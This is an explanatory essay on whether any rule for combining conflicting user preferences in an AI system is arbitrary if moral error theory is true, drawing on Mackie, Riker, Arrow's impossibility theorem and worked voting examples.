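# Combining People's Preferences When There Are No Moral Facts: Is Every Rule Arbitrary?

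## The problem: conflicting preferences and no objective standard

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' differing preferences, votes or judgments into one collective result. It goes back to eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival voting systems. It took its modern mathematical form in the twentieth century, largely through the work of the American economist Kenneth Arrow. Its usual subjects are elections, committees and economic policy. Developers of AI now face the same problem, because a single chatbot answers many people who want different things from it.

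Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. Someone might hold the metaethical view that nothing is objectively valuable and also want an AI system to do what people want. People want incompatible things, so the system needs a rule for combining their preferences. There are many such rules, and they give different results. Is there any reason to choose one over the others, apart from the taste of whoever picks it?

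### Moral error theory

The belief that nothing is objectively valuable has several versions, and moral error theory is the one that makes the question hardest. It holds that people who make moral judgments mean to state objective facts, but that there are no such facts, so the judgments are untrue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares this view to atheism. Someone who says "God loves you" is asserting something, and if the atheist is right, the assertion is untrue because there is no God. An error theorist thinks "stealing is wrong" is also an assertion, and is untrue because there are no objective moral facts. A critic can dispute either the claim about what people mean or the claim about what exists.

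The name comes from the Australian philosopher John Mackie. In *Ethics*, Mackie (1977) held that people cannot discover morality and have to make it, and he offered two main arguments against objective values. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* covers both in detail.) The argument from relativity starts from the fact that moral codes differ widely and discussion seldom settles the differences. For example, some societies approve of monogamy and others don't. Mackie thought it much more likely that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously than that one society has discovered moral facts about marriage that another has missed. The argument from queerness is that a moral fact would have to give people reasons to act regardless of what they wanted. Mackie could find nothing else like that in the universe, and no ordinary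 human faculty that could detect it.

Neither argument is decisive. A realist can reply that the societies agree on deeper principles and differ only in how they apply them, or that people can make moral claims without committing themselves to facts as strange as those Mackie described. But the question here is what follows for combining preferences if Mackie was right.

Philosophers also dispute what Mackie believed. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counts forty-six places where Mackie gives the chapter's thesis as the claim that there are no objective values, and none where he denies that there are moral values. On Berker's reading, Mackie thought that moral values exist and that human concerns and decisions create them. This would explain why the later chapters defend a moral theory, which would be odd if Mackie thought all morality was a mistake. The dispute makes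 little difference here, because on either reading nothing independent of human attitudes makes one outcome better than another. This report can still use "error theory" in its usual modern sense.

Three other positions are easy to mistake for this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), relativists hold that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the convictions or practices of some group, so "polygamy is wrong" may be true for one society and false for another. Expressivists hold that a person who calls stealing wrong is mainly expressing disapproval or a similar attitude, rather than describing something. Constructivists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), hold that any normative truths there are depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions.

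When preferences conflict, a constructivist can ask which rule rational agents would agree on and treat that rule as correct. A relativist can appeal to the standards of a particular society. An error theorist can ask what rational agents would agree on or what a society's standards are, but cannot take either answer as showing that a rule is morally right.

### Why serve preferences, and why conflict forces a choice

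An error theorist can still care what an AI does for other people. The 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that error theorists can deliberate about what to do, see that an action harms someone or does them good, and despise and oppose the Nazis as vehemently as anyone. They just don't believe that the Nazis' actions had a further property of wrongness. So an error theorist may want AI systems to help people for reasons that don't depend on moral facts. They may simply be fond of people. Or they may have a more selfish motive, since they are among the people the system will serve and would rather not live among others who are fighting over it.

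Preferences are a natural target for an error theorist, since they exist whatever the truth about ethics. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) sorts the proposed targets for AI alignment (the project of getting AI systems to act on an appropriate set of values) by how one would specify them. Some targets are psychological, such as what people prefer. Others are normative, such as acting with compassion and wisdom, or following whatever values the true moral theory endorses. An error theorist thinks no values fit that last description, but people do have preferences that an AI could satisfy, and social scientists have well-established methods for measuring them.

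This target has two complications. First, "preferences" might mean the preferences people have now or the ones they would have with full information and better reasoning. The person in this problem means current preferences. Switching to the better-informed ones wouldn't obviously end the conflict, and someone would have to decide which improvements to imagine. Second, as Dale and Saad stress, humanity includes sociopaths and sadists. An error theorist may well dislike their preferences and want to leave them out. That is consistent, but the error theorist would then be using their own preferences to decide which of other people's preferences count.

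If the aim is to serve everybody, that settles what the system should do when everybody agrees. When people disagree, "serve people's preferences" is an incomplete instruction, so Dale and Saad expect that any target of this kind will need a procedure, such as aggregation, to make it precise.

The designer, meaning the person or organization that decides how the system combines preferences, might try to avoid this conflict by giving each person their own AI. Dale and Saad allow that this may be fine for a personal assistant that can significantly affect only its user, but not for a system that can shape the whole future of humanity. Plenty of systems fall in between. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, rejecting the idea that an AI serving many people should maximize their aggregate preferences. They propose instead a variety of AI systems,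 each following norms that the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on. This removes the conflict where people reach agreement, but where they still differ about the norms, someone has to turn those differences into a decision, which is the same problem applied to norms instead of outcomes.

Any system that has to do one thing for everybody, and does it in a settled way, has an aggregation rule. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a preference profile, which is a list of each person's preferences over the same set of options, and returns a collective ranking or choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the word "function" literally, so the rule is just the pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever instructions or motives produced it. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and so is dictatorship, in which the collective result always matches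 the vote of one fixed person. A designer who ignores everyone and always chooses the same option is also using an aggregation rule.

Mackie accepted that requirements can hold inside a human institution, such as chess or promising. Likewise, a group that has adopted majority voting can truly say that a certain option won without making any metaphysical claims. But Mackie held that nobody is ever "logically committed" to an institution. The rules of chess can't show that anyone has to play chess, and it is hard to see how the rules of majority voting could show that a group has to vote.

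### Five people and four answers

A small invented case will make the disagreement between rules exact. Five people use the same AI system, and one of its users has asked whether the law should allow assisted dying. The system will give a single answer to everyone who asks, and there are four candidates:

- A: it argues that the law should allow assisted dying.
- B: it argues that the law should forbid it.
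- C: it sets out the best case for each side at length.
- D: it declines to discuss the matter.

Three of the five people favour assisted dying and rank the answers A, C, D, B, from best to worst. The other two oppose it and rank them B, C, D, A. These rankings are ordinal, meaning that they give the order of a person's preferences but not their strength, so they don't show whether someone finds C nearly as good as their favourite or barely tolerable.

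Gambles bring out more. Offer one of the three a choice between C for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and otherwise B. If *p* is close to 1 they will take the gamble, and if it is close to 0 they will take C. Somewhere in between they will not mind which they get. Suppose this happens at *p* = 0.4. Now give A, their favourite, the number 1, and give B, the answer they like least, the number 0. The number for C has to equal the average value of the gamble they find exactly as good:

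0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

Numbers that come from choices like these are called von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities, after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual definition, in which utilities represent a person's preferences when the person ranks gambles by their expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences over gambles meet a few conditions. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and their preferences must not be circular. No outcome may be so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. And if the person prefers one gamble to another,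 mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion must not reverse the preference.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the end points was a convenience. If we multiply all the utilities by 50 and add 10, A becomes 60, C becomes 30 and B becomes 10. The new numbers fit the same choices, since 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30, and so would numbers with any other zero and any other positive unit. Squaring the original numbers keeps the options in the same order but turns C's 0.4 into 0.16. That would mean the person is indifferent between C and a gamble between A and B when the chance of A is only 16 per cent, and they aren't. VNM utility therefore contains more information than a ranking, though less than the word "utility" suggests.

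These are the utilities for all five people, with each person's favourite at 1 and least favourite at 0:

| | A: argue for | B: argue against | C: both sides | D: decline | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A, C, D, B |
| Two people (each) | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | B, C, D, A |

The 0.95 means that each of the two would give up C only for a gamble with better than a 95 per cent chance of B. They would be almost as happy with a fair hearing as with the system taking their side. The three also rank a fair hearing second, but well below their first choice.

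Each row of the table has its own zero and its own unit, so the numbers under C don't show that C matters more to the two than to the three. The 1 under A and the 1 under B mean only that A is the three's favourite and B is the two's. Nothing so far shows whether the three want A as much as the two want B, or whether that comparison even makes sense.

The example also simplifies real preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a utility function can misrepresent people whose values are incommensurable, who may have no settled preference between, say, a frank answer and a kind one. They also deny that rationality requires anyone to meet conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They may be right about both, but the five people in the example have complete and orderly preferences and still conflict, so their conflict does not come from confusion about what they want.

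The five people agree on only one of the six pairs of options, with all of them preferring C to D. On each of the other five pairs, the three disagree with the two. A designer who wanted to act only on what everyone accepts could rule out D, since C is available, but could not narrow the choice further.

That leaves a great many rules. There are 24 ways to rank four options without ties, so five people can produce 24⁵, or 7,962,624, profiles. A rule that picks one winner for each profile has four choices each time, so there are 4 to the power of 7,962,624 such rules, a number with almost 4.8 million digits. This counts only rules that ignore utilities. Nearly all of them are absurd, but even the handful of sensible ones don't all pick the same winner. With the numbers in the table, A wins under some familiar rules and C under others. B loses under all the usual rules that treat the five people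 alike, but it can win under a rule that gives enough extra weight to the two who favour it.

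## What it means to call an aggregation rule arbitrary

Here is the suspicion that choosing among these rules is only a matter of taste, written out as an argument:

1. There are no moral facts.
2. People's preferences do not themselves settle which rule should combine them.
3. Different rules give different results from the same preferences.
4. Only moral facts or the preferences themselves could favour one rule over another.
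5. So the choice of rule is arbitrary.

Whether this works depends on what "arbitrary" means, and the word has at least three uses. A choice is *undetermined* by some data if the data fit more than one option. It is *groundless* if there is no reason to make it rather than another. It is *aim-dependent* if there are reasons to make it, but only for someone with certain aims. Suppose a map shows a motorway and a coast road to the same town. The map doesn't determine which road to take, but a driver in a hurry has a reason to take the motorway, and one who wants to see the sea has a reason to take the coast road. The choice is therefore undetermined by the map and aim-dependent, but not groundless.

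Proving that the choice of an aggregation rule is undetermined does not prove that it is groundless, though the two are easy to confuse. We can grant premise 1, which is what error theorists believe, and test the other premises to see which conclusion the argument supports.

### Preferences about procedures

Premise 2 looks secure in the five-person example, since none of the five rankings is about voting. One designer can apply majority voting to the profile and another can apply a different rule, without either getting anyone's preferences wrong.

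But people have preferences about procedures too. Many would want a group to vote even when they expected to lose. The designer could ask the five which rule they want, and if they all named the same one, that would be about as good an answer as their preferences could give. The designer would still be relying on another rule, "use whatever rule everybody wants", but hardly anyone would object to it.

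But they have a motive to disagree about the rule. If they care only about the system's answer, the three will want a rule under which A wins, and the two will want one under which B wins or, failing that, C. The designer then has a second set of conflicting preferences and needs another rule to combine them.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for this reason AI designers cannot just "let the AI figure it out". A process for combining views can address questions about its own design, but how it handles them depends on how somebody set it up. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which women in the United States and elsewhere first gained when men voted for it. Preferences about procedures may narrow the choice a good deal, but at least one step has to rest on something other than those preferences, so Premise 2 still stands.

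### Riker's argument and Gerry Mackie's reply

The five-person example is enough to make premise 3 true. Under majority voting, A beats each of the other answers by three votes to two. The Borda count gives an option three points for each person who ranks it first, two for second, one for third and none for last. C gets two points from each person, for a total of 10. A gets 9, B gets 6 and D gets 5, so C wins.

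The American political scientist William Riker built a much larger argument on results like this in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) recounts the main steps. Riker imagined an observer, Zeus, who knows every voter's true tastes but still cannot predict the winner without knowing the voting method. He also cited a real case in which scientists ranked possible sets of spacecraft trajectories. Two voting methods picked one set, two others picked a second, and plurality voting, which counts only first choices, would have picked a third.

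Riker also stressed that majority preferences can form a cycle. A majority may prefer X to Y, another majority Y to Z, and a third Z to X. The winner may then depend on the order in which people vote on the pairs, which gives power to whoever sets the agenda. He concluded that a result is sometimes as much a product of the method as of what people want, and that we usually can't tell when. The doctrine he called populism holds that voting discovers a popular will, which government should carry out. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) quotes Riker as saying that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty."

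Riker's complaint is different from the one in the five-step argument. He was attacking the idea that voting discovers a collective will that already exists. A designer who wants to serve five people doesn't have to believe they have one. If Riker is right, the designer shouldn't describe the winning answer as "what the users want", but may still have reasons for choosing the rule that produced it. Riker also called all voting methods "morally imperfect", a criticism an error theorist can't make.

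The fullest reply came from another political scientist, Gerry Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*. (This is not the John Mackie of moral error theory.) Gerry Mackie accepts that sensible rules can disagree, and gives an example with 100 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 51 | X, Y, Z |
| 35 | Z, Y, X |
| 14 | Y, Z, X |

X beats each rival by 51 votes to 49, although all 49 opposing voters rank it last. The Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives Y 114 points, X 102 and Z 84, so Y wins.

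In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009), Gerry Mackie argues that the choice among commonly used rules matters little in practice. The rules give different results in contrived examples but tend to agree when applied to the preferences of real voters. Early calculations made circular majorities look common because they assumed that every possible ranking was equally likely. Real people live in the same world and have much the same nature, so their rankings tend to resemble one another, which makes circular majorities rare.

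If he is right, the choice of rule matters less than Riker thought. But premise 3 is only that rules can give different results, and in real elections they sometimes do. In Romania's 2009 presidential election, Basescu won the run-off with 50.33 per cent of the vote. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports Warren Smith's analysis of campaign polls, which suggests that two candidates eliminated in the first round would each have beaten Basescu head to head. One of them, Oprescu, would probably have won under approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

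In both the five-person example and the table of 100 voters, a narrow majority has a favourite that everyone else ranks last, and everyone ranks a compromise fairly high. Divisive questions may well produce this pattern, and they are the ones for which a designer most needs a rule.

The reply is also limited because the rules that tend to agree are ones Gerry Mackie has already selected from countless possible rules. He keeps those that satisfy equality, which gives each person's view the same weight, and centrality, which puts the result as close as practicable to what the most people would choose. He says he aims to identify and clarify these values, not to justify them. An error theorist may like both criteria but can't treat them as morally correct, so the agreement among the remaining rules doesn't show that one of them is the right kind of rule.

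He does suggest that people who didn't know which voter they were going to be would pick both criteria. Perhaps they would, but that would be a reason based on what they wanted for themselves, and premise 4 doesn't allow such reasons.

### Reasons that come from aims

Premise 4 is the weak point. Designers have aims, and some rules serve those aims better than others. Suppose the company running the system wants all five people to keep using it. If one of the five dictated every answer, the others would probably leave. That gives the company a reason to avoid dictatorship that is neither a moral fact nor anything in the five people's rankings.

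A defender of the argument could reply that the designer's aims are preferences too, and that premise 4 was meant to include them. That makes premise 4 more plausible. But "the preferences" must then include the designer's in premise 2 as well, which makes that premise doubtful, because what the designer wants from a rule may well settle which rule to use.

Jaquet (2023), in *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory*, defends a version of error theory that leaves room for reasons of this kind. You may have a reason not to speak with your mouth full because of the local etiquette, and a reason to quit smoking because you don't want cancer. Jaquet denies only moral reasons, such as a moral reason not to set a cat on fire, which would have to hold whatever the local conventions were and whatever you wanted. John Mackie took a similar view of everyday advice about means and ends.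 As *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory* quotes him, a person's desires together with causal relations "constitute the reason", and there is nothing mysterious about either.

Streumer (2017), in *Unbelievable Errors*, goes much further. On Streumer's view all normative judgments are false, including judgments about which means to take to one's ends. "You ought to avoid dictatorship if you want to keep your users" would then be as false as "stealing is wrong". (Streumer also argues that nobody can believe this theory, and that this makes it more likely to be true, since it undermines the objections to it.)

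How far a moral error theory extends to other normative claims depends on its objection to moral facts. One objection is that moral facts would give people reasons regardless of what those people want. Another is that moral facts would be irreducibly normative, meaning that they would not be identical to any ordinary fact we could discover by observation. Jaquet argues that critics who think every moral error theory must extend to other normative claims have confused these two objections.

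One such critic, Guy Fletcher, imagines two planets. People on one say that something is good for someone if it maximizes their pleasure, and people on the other say that it is good for someone if it best satisfies their informed preferences. The two groups seem to disagree, and Fletcher infers that facts about what is good for someone are irreducible as well. Jaquet replies that even if these facts are irreducible, they may give reasons only to people with the relevant desires. An error theorist who objects to reasons that don't depend on desires can therefore accept such facts. John Mackie's argument from queerness, at least as an objection to desire-independent reasons, doesn't lead to Streumer's conclusion.

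If Streumer is right anyway, the choice of an aggregation rule is groundless, but so is the decision to fix a software bug, or to build the system at all. The problem would not be specific to combining preferences. A designer who wanted to keep the users and expected dictatorship to drive them away would still probably avoid that rule.

The argument therefore establishes that people's preferences about the options leave the choice of rule undetermined. This follows from premises 2 and 3 without premise 1, so a moral realist has to accept it too. The argument establishes that the choice is groundless only if error theory covers every kind of reason. If there are no moral facts but there are still ordinary means-end reasons, the choice is aim-dependent.

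A designer's aims can provide reasons to choose one rule over another. Someone who wants the five to count equally has a reason to reject dictatorship, but majority voting and the Borda count both count them equally, so A and C are both still possible. A designer who also wants to spare people their least favourite answer has a reason to choose a rule under which C wins, while one who wants an answer that no majority would vote to replace has a reason to choose a rule under which A wins. These two designers disagree about what to do, though neither need be mistaken about any fact. A third designer might not care about anything that separates the two rules. That person's choice between them would be groundless and could just as well be made by tossing a coin.

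A choice that depends on the designer's aims can still be criticized. If a designer adopts majority voting to keep the peace and the two people who lose the vote leave in anger, the choice was a mistake by the designer's own standards.

### Moving the moral commitments elsewhere

Some people who work on AI hope that aggregation will let them leave moral philosophy unsolved and have the system do what people collectively want. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that this "merely relocates" the moral commitments. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and which procedure to use to combine them.

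The decisions a designer makes before choosing a rule can change the result by themselves. Suppose the designer asks the five people only for their favourite answer. C gets no votes, and the designer never learns that all five rank it second. Or suppose the designer keeps majority voting but counts two more people, who don't use the system but would live under the law. If both have the same ranking as the two opponents of assisted dying, B now wins by four votes to three.

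How researchers measure preferences can make a large difference to results in real research too. Seth Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from minus 6 per cent, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means giving the future no value. Some of the spread came from differences in what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from differences in how the researchers measured the rates.

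Even if the system were programmed with moral considerations instead of people's votes, somebody would still have to choose a rule for combining them. Baum and Slavkovik describe a system deciding whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and is also an important record of war. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the picture up wins by two to one. If it scores each option only by the consideration it treats as most decisive, both options can get negative scores.

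Baum and Slavkovik say that such choices need a normative justification of their own. An error theorist can't accept this if it means showing that a choice is morally correct. But most of the relocation claim is still true if we replace "moral commitments" with "aims". A designer who claims only to be doing what people want has already used their own aims to decide who counts and how. Even giving everyone equal weight is a decision, and people don't always want it. As Baum and Slavkovik point out, a group ordering lunch might give priority to the person whose birthday it is.

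They recommend that designers state their assumptions openly and let others challenge and revise them. An error theorist who cares about the five users has a reason to follow that advice. If A wins by majority vote, the two who lose can then see that the designer chose the rule and try to persuade the designer to choose another.

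## Arrow's theorem and the standing of its conditions

Three people and three options are enough to produce a majority cycle of the kind Riker stressed:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | Y, Z, X |
| 3 | Z, X, Y |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, persons 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and persons 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. Whichever option a designer picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative to it.

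Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. He, Borda and their successors studied the properties of voting methods one method at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow instead started with some properties a rule might have and asked which rules have all of them.

### The theorem

Arrow's conditions, in their modern form, are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible preference profile.
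- Social ordering: the result is always complete, so that it compares every pair of options (perhaps as a tie), and transitive, so that if X is at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, then X is at least as high as Z.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, the social ordering puts X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if everyone ranks X against Y the same way in two profiles, the social ordering also ranks X against Y the same way in both.
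- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the social ordering always follows, whatever the others want.

The theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and more than one, but finitely many, people.

This problem arises only when there are three or more options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when an odd number of people choose between two options, majority voting is the only rule that always picks a single winner, treats the voters alike, treats the options alike, and never makes a winner lose because somebody ranked it higher (Grossi 2021, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*).

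### Why a dictator appears

The usual proof shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions has a dictator. A group is decisive if the social ordering follows its members whenever they all prefer one option to another, whatever anyone else wants. A dictator is a decisive group of one. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) divides the argument into two steps. The first shows that a group that is decisive over one pair of options is decisive over every pair, and the second shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

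For the first step, suppose everyone in a group G prefers X to Y, everyone else prefers Y to X, and the social ordering puts X above Y. By IIA, G wins whenever people split over X and Y in this way. Now let G's members rank X above Y and Y above Z, and let everyone else put Y above both X and Z. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule can handle this profile. The social ordering puts X above Y because G wins on that pair, and Y above Z by weak Pareto, since everyone prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it puts X above Z. The people outside G may rank X and Z either way, so G is decisive for X over Z, meaning that it wins whatever the others prefer. By IIA, this remains true wherever people put Y. A similar argument shows that G is decisive for Z over Y, and by swapping one option at a time we can reach every pair.

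The second step starts with the group of all the people, which is decisive by weak Pareto. Take any decisive group with two or more members and split it into two parts. Let the first part rank X, Y, Z, let the second rank Y, Z, X, and let everyone outside the group rank Z, X, Y. This is the three-person cycle again, with groups in place of persons. Both parts prefer Y to Z, so Y comes above Z. Because the social ordering is complete, X either comes above Z or doesn't:

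- If X comes above Z, the first part has got its way on that pair against everybody else. By the first step, it is decisive.
- If X doesn't come above Z, then Z is at least as high as X. Since Y is above Z, transitivity puts Y above X. Only the second part prefers Y to X, so the second part is decisive.

Either way there is a smaller decisive group. We can repeat the split until one person is left, and that person is a dictator.

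*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) bases a whole proof on the cycle. If a rule lacks one of the properties that lead to dictatorship, the proof constructs a profile from which that rule produces a cycle.

### An irrelevant alternative in the five-person example

Majority voting meets IIA, because to compare two options it needs only the votes on those two. In the five-person example it produces the ordering A, C, D, B. The Borda count doesn't meet IIA, and D shows why. Everyone ranks D below C, so it is hard to see how it could matter to the choice between C and A. But it does:

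| Borda scores | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rankings | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 | C |
| D removed | 6 | 4 | 5 | – | A |
| D kept, but everyone ranks it last | 11 | 9 | 10 | 0 | A |

The last row violates IIA, because A has overtaken C even though nobody has changed their mind about A and C. Removing D is the more striking case, but it isn't strictly a violation, since IIA compares different preferences over the same options.

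This happens because the two opponents of assisted dying originally put D between C and A, so each gave C two more points than A. Once D drops to the bottom of their rankings, the gap is only one point. In effect, the Borda count treats the number of options between C and A as a sign of how strongly someone prefers C. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives a weaker version of IIA that the Borda count meets. This version lets the comparison of two options depend on their order and on how many others lie between them.

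It's a crude sign of strength. A designer who wanted C to win more comfortably could add a few more feeble answers like D.

### What could support each condition

Arrow called his conditions value judgments. An error theorist can't accept them as truths about how societies ought to decide, but the proof doesn't depend on their being true. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) treat conditions of this kind as positions people hold about how decisions get made, and don't judge which are good. Read that way, Arrow's theorem is about which wishes a designer can satisfy together. The theorem leaves open whether a designer has any reason to want each condition.

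The reason for requiring unrestricted domain is practical. Arrow argued that if we choose a rule before finding out what people want, it has to work for any preferences they might have. Most designers of AI systems are in this position. The argument for the condition weakens as they learn more about people's preferences. For example, if a group is dividing a pie and its members are known to be selfish, the rule needn't cover people who want a smaller slice.

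The case for requiring a social ordering seems to rest on what it takes to be a rational agent. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) asked for methods that "imply rational behavior on the part of the community", and identified rationality with maximizing something. The economist James Buchanan objected that this transfers a property of individuals to groups. His objection has less force against an AI system, because the system is a single thing that makes choices. Even so, a system that only has to give one answer can pick a winner without ranking all the options.

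Arrow later offered a more practical reason, that the outcome shouldn't depend on the path taken to it. In the three-person cycle, if the group votes on X and Y first and then puts the winner against Z, Z wins. If it starts with Y and Z, X wins. A designer who doesn't want the order of votes to decide the outcome has a reason to avoid cycles. However, Charles Plott showed in 1973 that the outcome can be independent of the path without a full ordering. It is enough for the group's strict preferences to be transitive, even if ties are not.

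Weak Pareto comes closest to following from the aim of serving people's preferences. Arrow thought only someone who wanted to deny people what they want could dispute it. If all five prefer C to D, a designer whose only aim is to serve them has no obvious motive for ranking D higher.

Non-dictatorship is different, because serving one person is also a way of serving preferences. A designer might reject dictatorship because they like fairness, or because they fear the other users will leave. A designer who wanted only to please themselves could drop the condition and avoid the theorem's impossibility result without giving up anything they wanted. The condition also rules out less than most tastes for fairness would, since it allows a rule under which one person nearly always wins.

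IIA has the least support, though Arrow argued for it in several ways. He argued that if a candidate dies after the vote, the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on how people ranked the dead one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the options change in that case and the preferences stay the same, whereas IIA is about changed preferences over the same options. Arrow also argued that we can't observe preferences about options that aren't available. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames IIA on the influence of logical positivism, the doctrine that a factual claim has meaning only if observation can test it. Even if we accept the doctrine, D is an available answer, and the designer can ask people about it.

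Arrow also imagined a community that gives its wine-lovers more wine and less bread, and then has all its wine destroyed. He felt that the wine-lovers would then have no claim to extra bread. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, reply that we can agree with him and still use other preferences when comparing two distributions of bread and wine.

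A better argument for IIA is that rules without it are often easy to manipulate. Suppose one of the three supporters of assisted dying pretends to rank the answers A, D, B, C. C's Borda score falls from 10 to 8, and A wins with 9. Borda is said to have replied to this complaint that his scheme was for honest people. A designer whose users aren't all honest has a practical reason to want IIA, though a weaker one if users know too little about each other's rankings to cheat successfully. But a designer who wants to serve people's preferences also has a reason to take account of how they rank D, since that is information about what they want.

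### A society with only one profile

In 1952 the economist Ian Little objected to comparing profiles. If people's tastes changed, he wrote, we would have "a new world and a new order", and the new order needn't resemble the old one in any particular way. Paul Samuelson, who had developed a rival approach to social welfare with Abram Bergson, agreed. Three people can rank three options in 2,197 combinations if we allow ties, and Samuelson held that a society needs an ordering for only one of them. IIA restricts how the orderings for different profiles relate to each other, so it excludes nothing when there is only one profile.

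This objection is more useful to a designer who has already collected the five rankings and will use them once than to one who must announce the rule before collecting them.

Parks (1976), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, independently in the same year, replied by proving versions of the theorem for one fixed profile. These versions replace IIA with neutrality, which requires that if people divide over X and Y exactly as they divide over two other options, the social ordering must treat both pairs the same way. They also require the profile to contain enough disagreement.

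*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives a short proof for two people. Let the first rank X, Y, Z and the second Z, X, Y. Both prefer X to Y, so X comes above Y in the social ranking. Under neutrality, whoever wins one disagreement wins them all and is therefore a dictator. If X comes above Z, the first person wins, and if Z comes above X, the second does. If X and Z tie, Z comes above Y because X does, so the second person wins the disagreement over Y and Z.

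But a dictator in a single profile may have no special power. Feldman and Serrano mention a five-member committee that uses majority voting, where three members have identical preferences. All three count as dictators, because the result agrees with them on every pair. The same is true in the five-person example, where the three supporters of assisted dying happen to be the majority each time. Feldman and Serrano still think the theorem matters, because the dictator would be much less welcome in other profiles.

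The Borda count avoids this result by violating neutrality. Three people prefer A to both B and C, and two prefer both B and C to A, yet the Borda count ranks A above B but below C.

Samuelson argued against neutrality using an example with 100 chocolates. Suppose one person has them all, and we think it would be better to give one to somebody else. Both people want as many as they can get, so the first opposes and the second favors this transfer, just as they would a transfer of the whole box. Neutrality then requires us to prefer transferring the whole box too. Feldman and Serrano reply that we could avoid this conclusion by being indifferent to the first transfer, and that any rule that only counts preferences, such as majority voting, satisfies neutrality.

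An error theorist can't say that Samuelson was right about what is fair. But Fleurbaey and Mongin show that aiming to serve only preferences doesn't commit a designer to neutrality. Their example is a method for ranking divisions of a stock of goods. For each person, it finds the fraction of the whole stock that the person would consider exactly as good as what the division gives them. It then ranks each division by the smallest of these fractions. The method uses nothing about people except their ordinal preferences, treats everyone alike and has no dictator, but it violates both neutrality and IIA. On their account, the number of profiles was a "red herring", because Samuelson's approach could take any profile as its starting point. The real dispute was over whether to accept conditions like neutrality and IIA.

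Their method can't be used to choose between A and C, because answers to a question aren't goods to divide. But it shows that how much Arrow's theorem matters depends on conditions that a designer might want to drop.

### Ways out and what they cost

The preferences people have may make a designer's task easier. Preferences are single-peaked if we can place the options on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always gives an ordering, and the median voter's favourite wins. Without D, the five-person example fits this pattern, with C between A and B. The median voter is one of the three who favour A, so A beats the compromise, C.

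With D included, the options can't be arranged on a line that makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. C and D would both have to lie between A and B, so whichever was nearer to A would be further from B. The three would have to prefer one and the two the other, but all five prefer C to D. Majority voting still gives an ordering here, because three people share a ranking, but a designer can't count on that. There is some evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

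We could also give up a complete ordering. A rule that ranks two options only when everybody agrees about them meets all the other conditions. In the example, this rule eliminates only D.

Relaxing transitivity for ties has a similar drawback. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that Arrow's other conditions then imply an oligarchy, a group whose unanimous preferences always prevail and whose members can each veto any strict ranking they oppose. If all five people belong to the oligarchy, every pair except C and D is tied. If only the three belong, A wins and the other two people have no say.

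Dropping IIA allows the Borda count, but its result can change when somebody adds a weak option or misreports a ranking. Range normalization, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, also weakens IIA.

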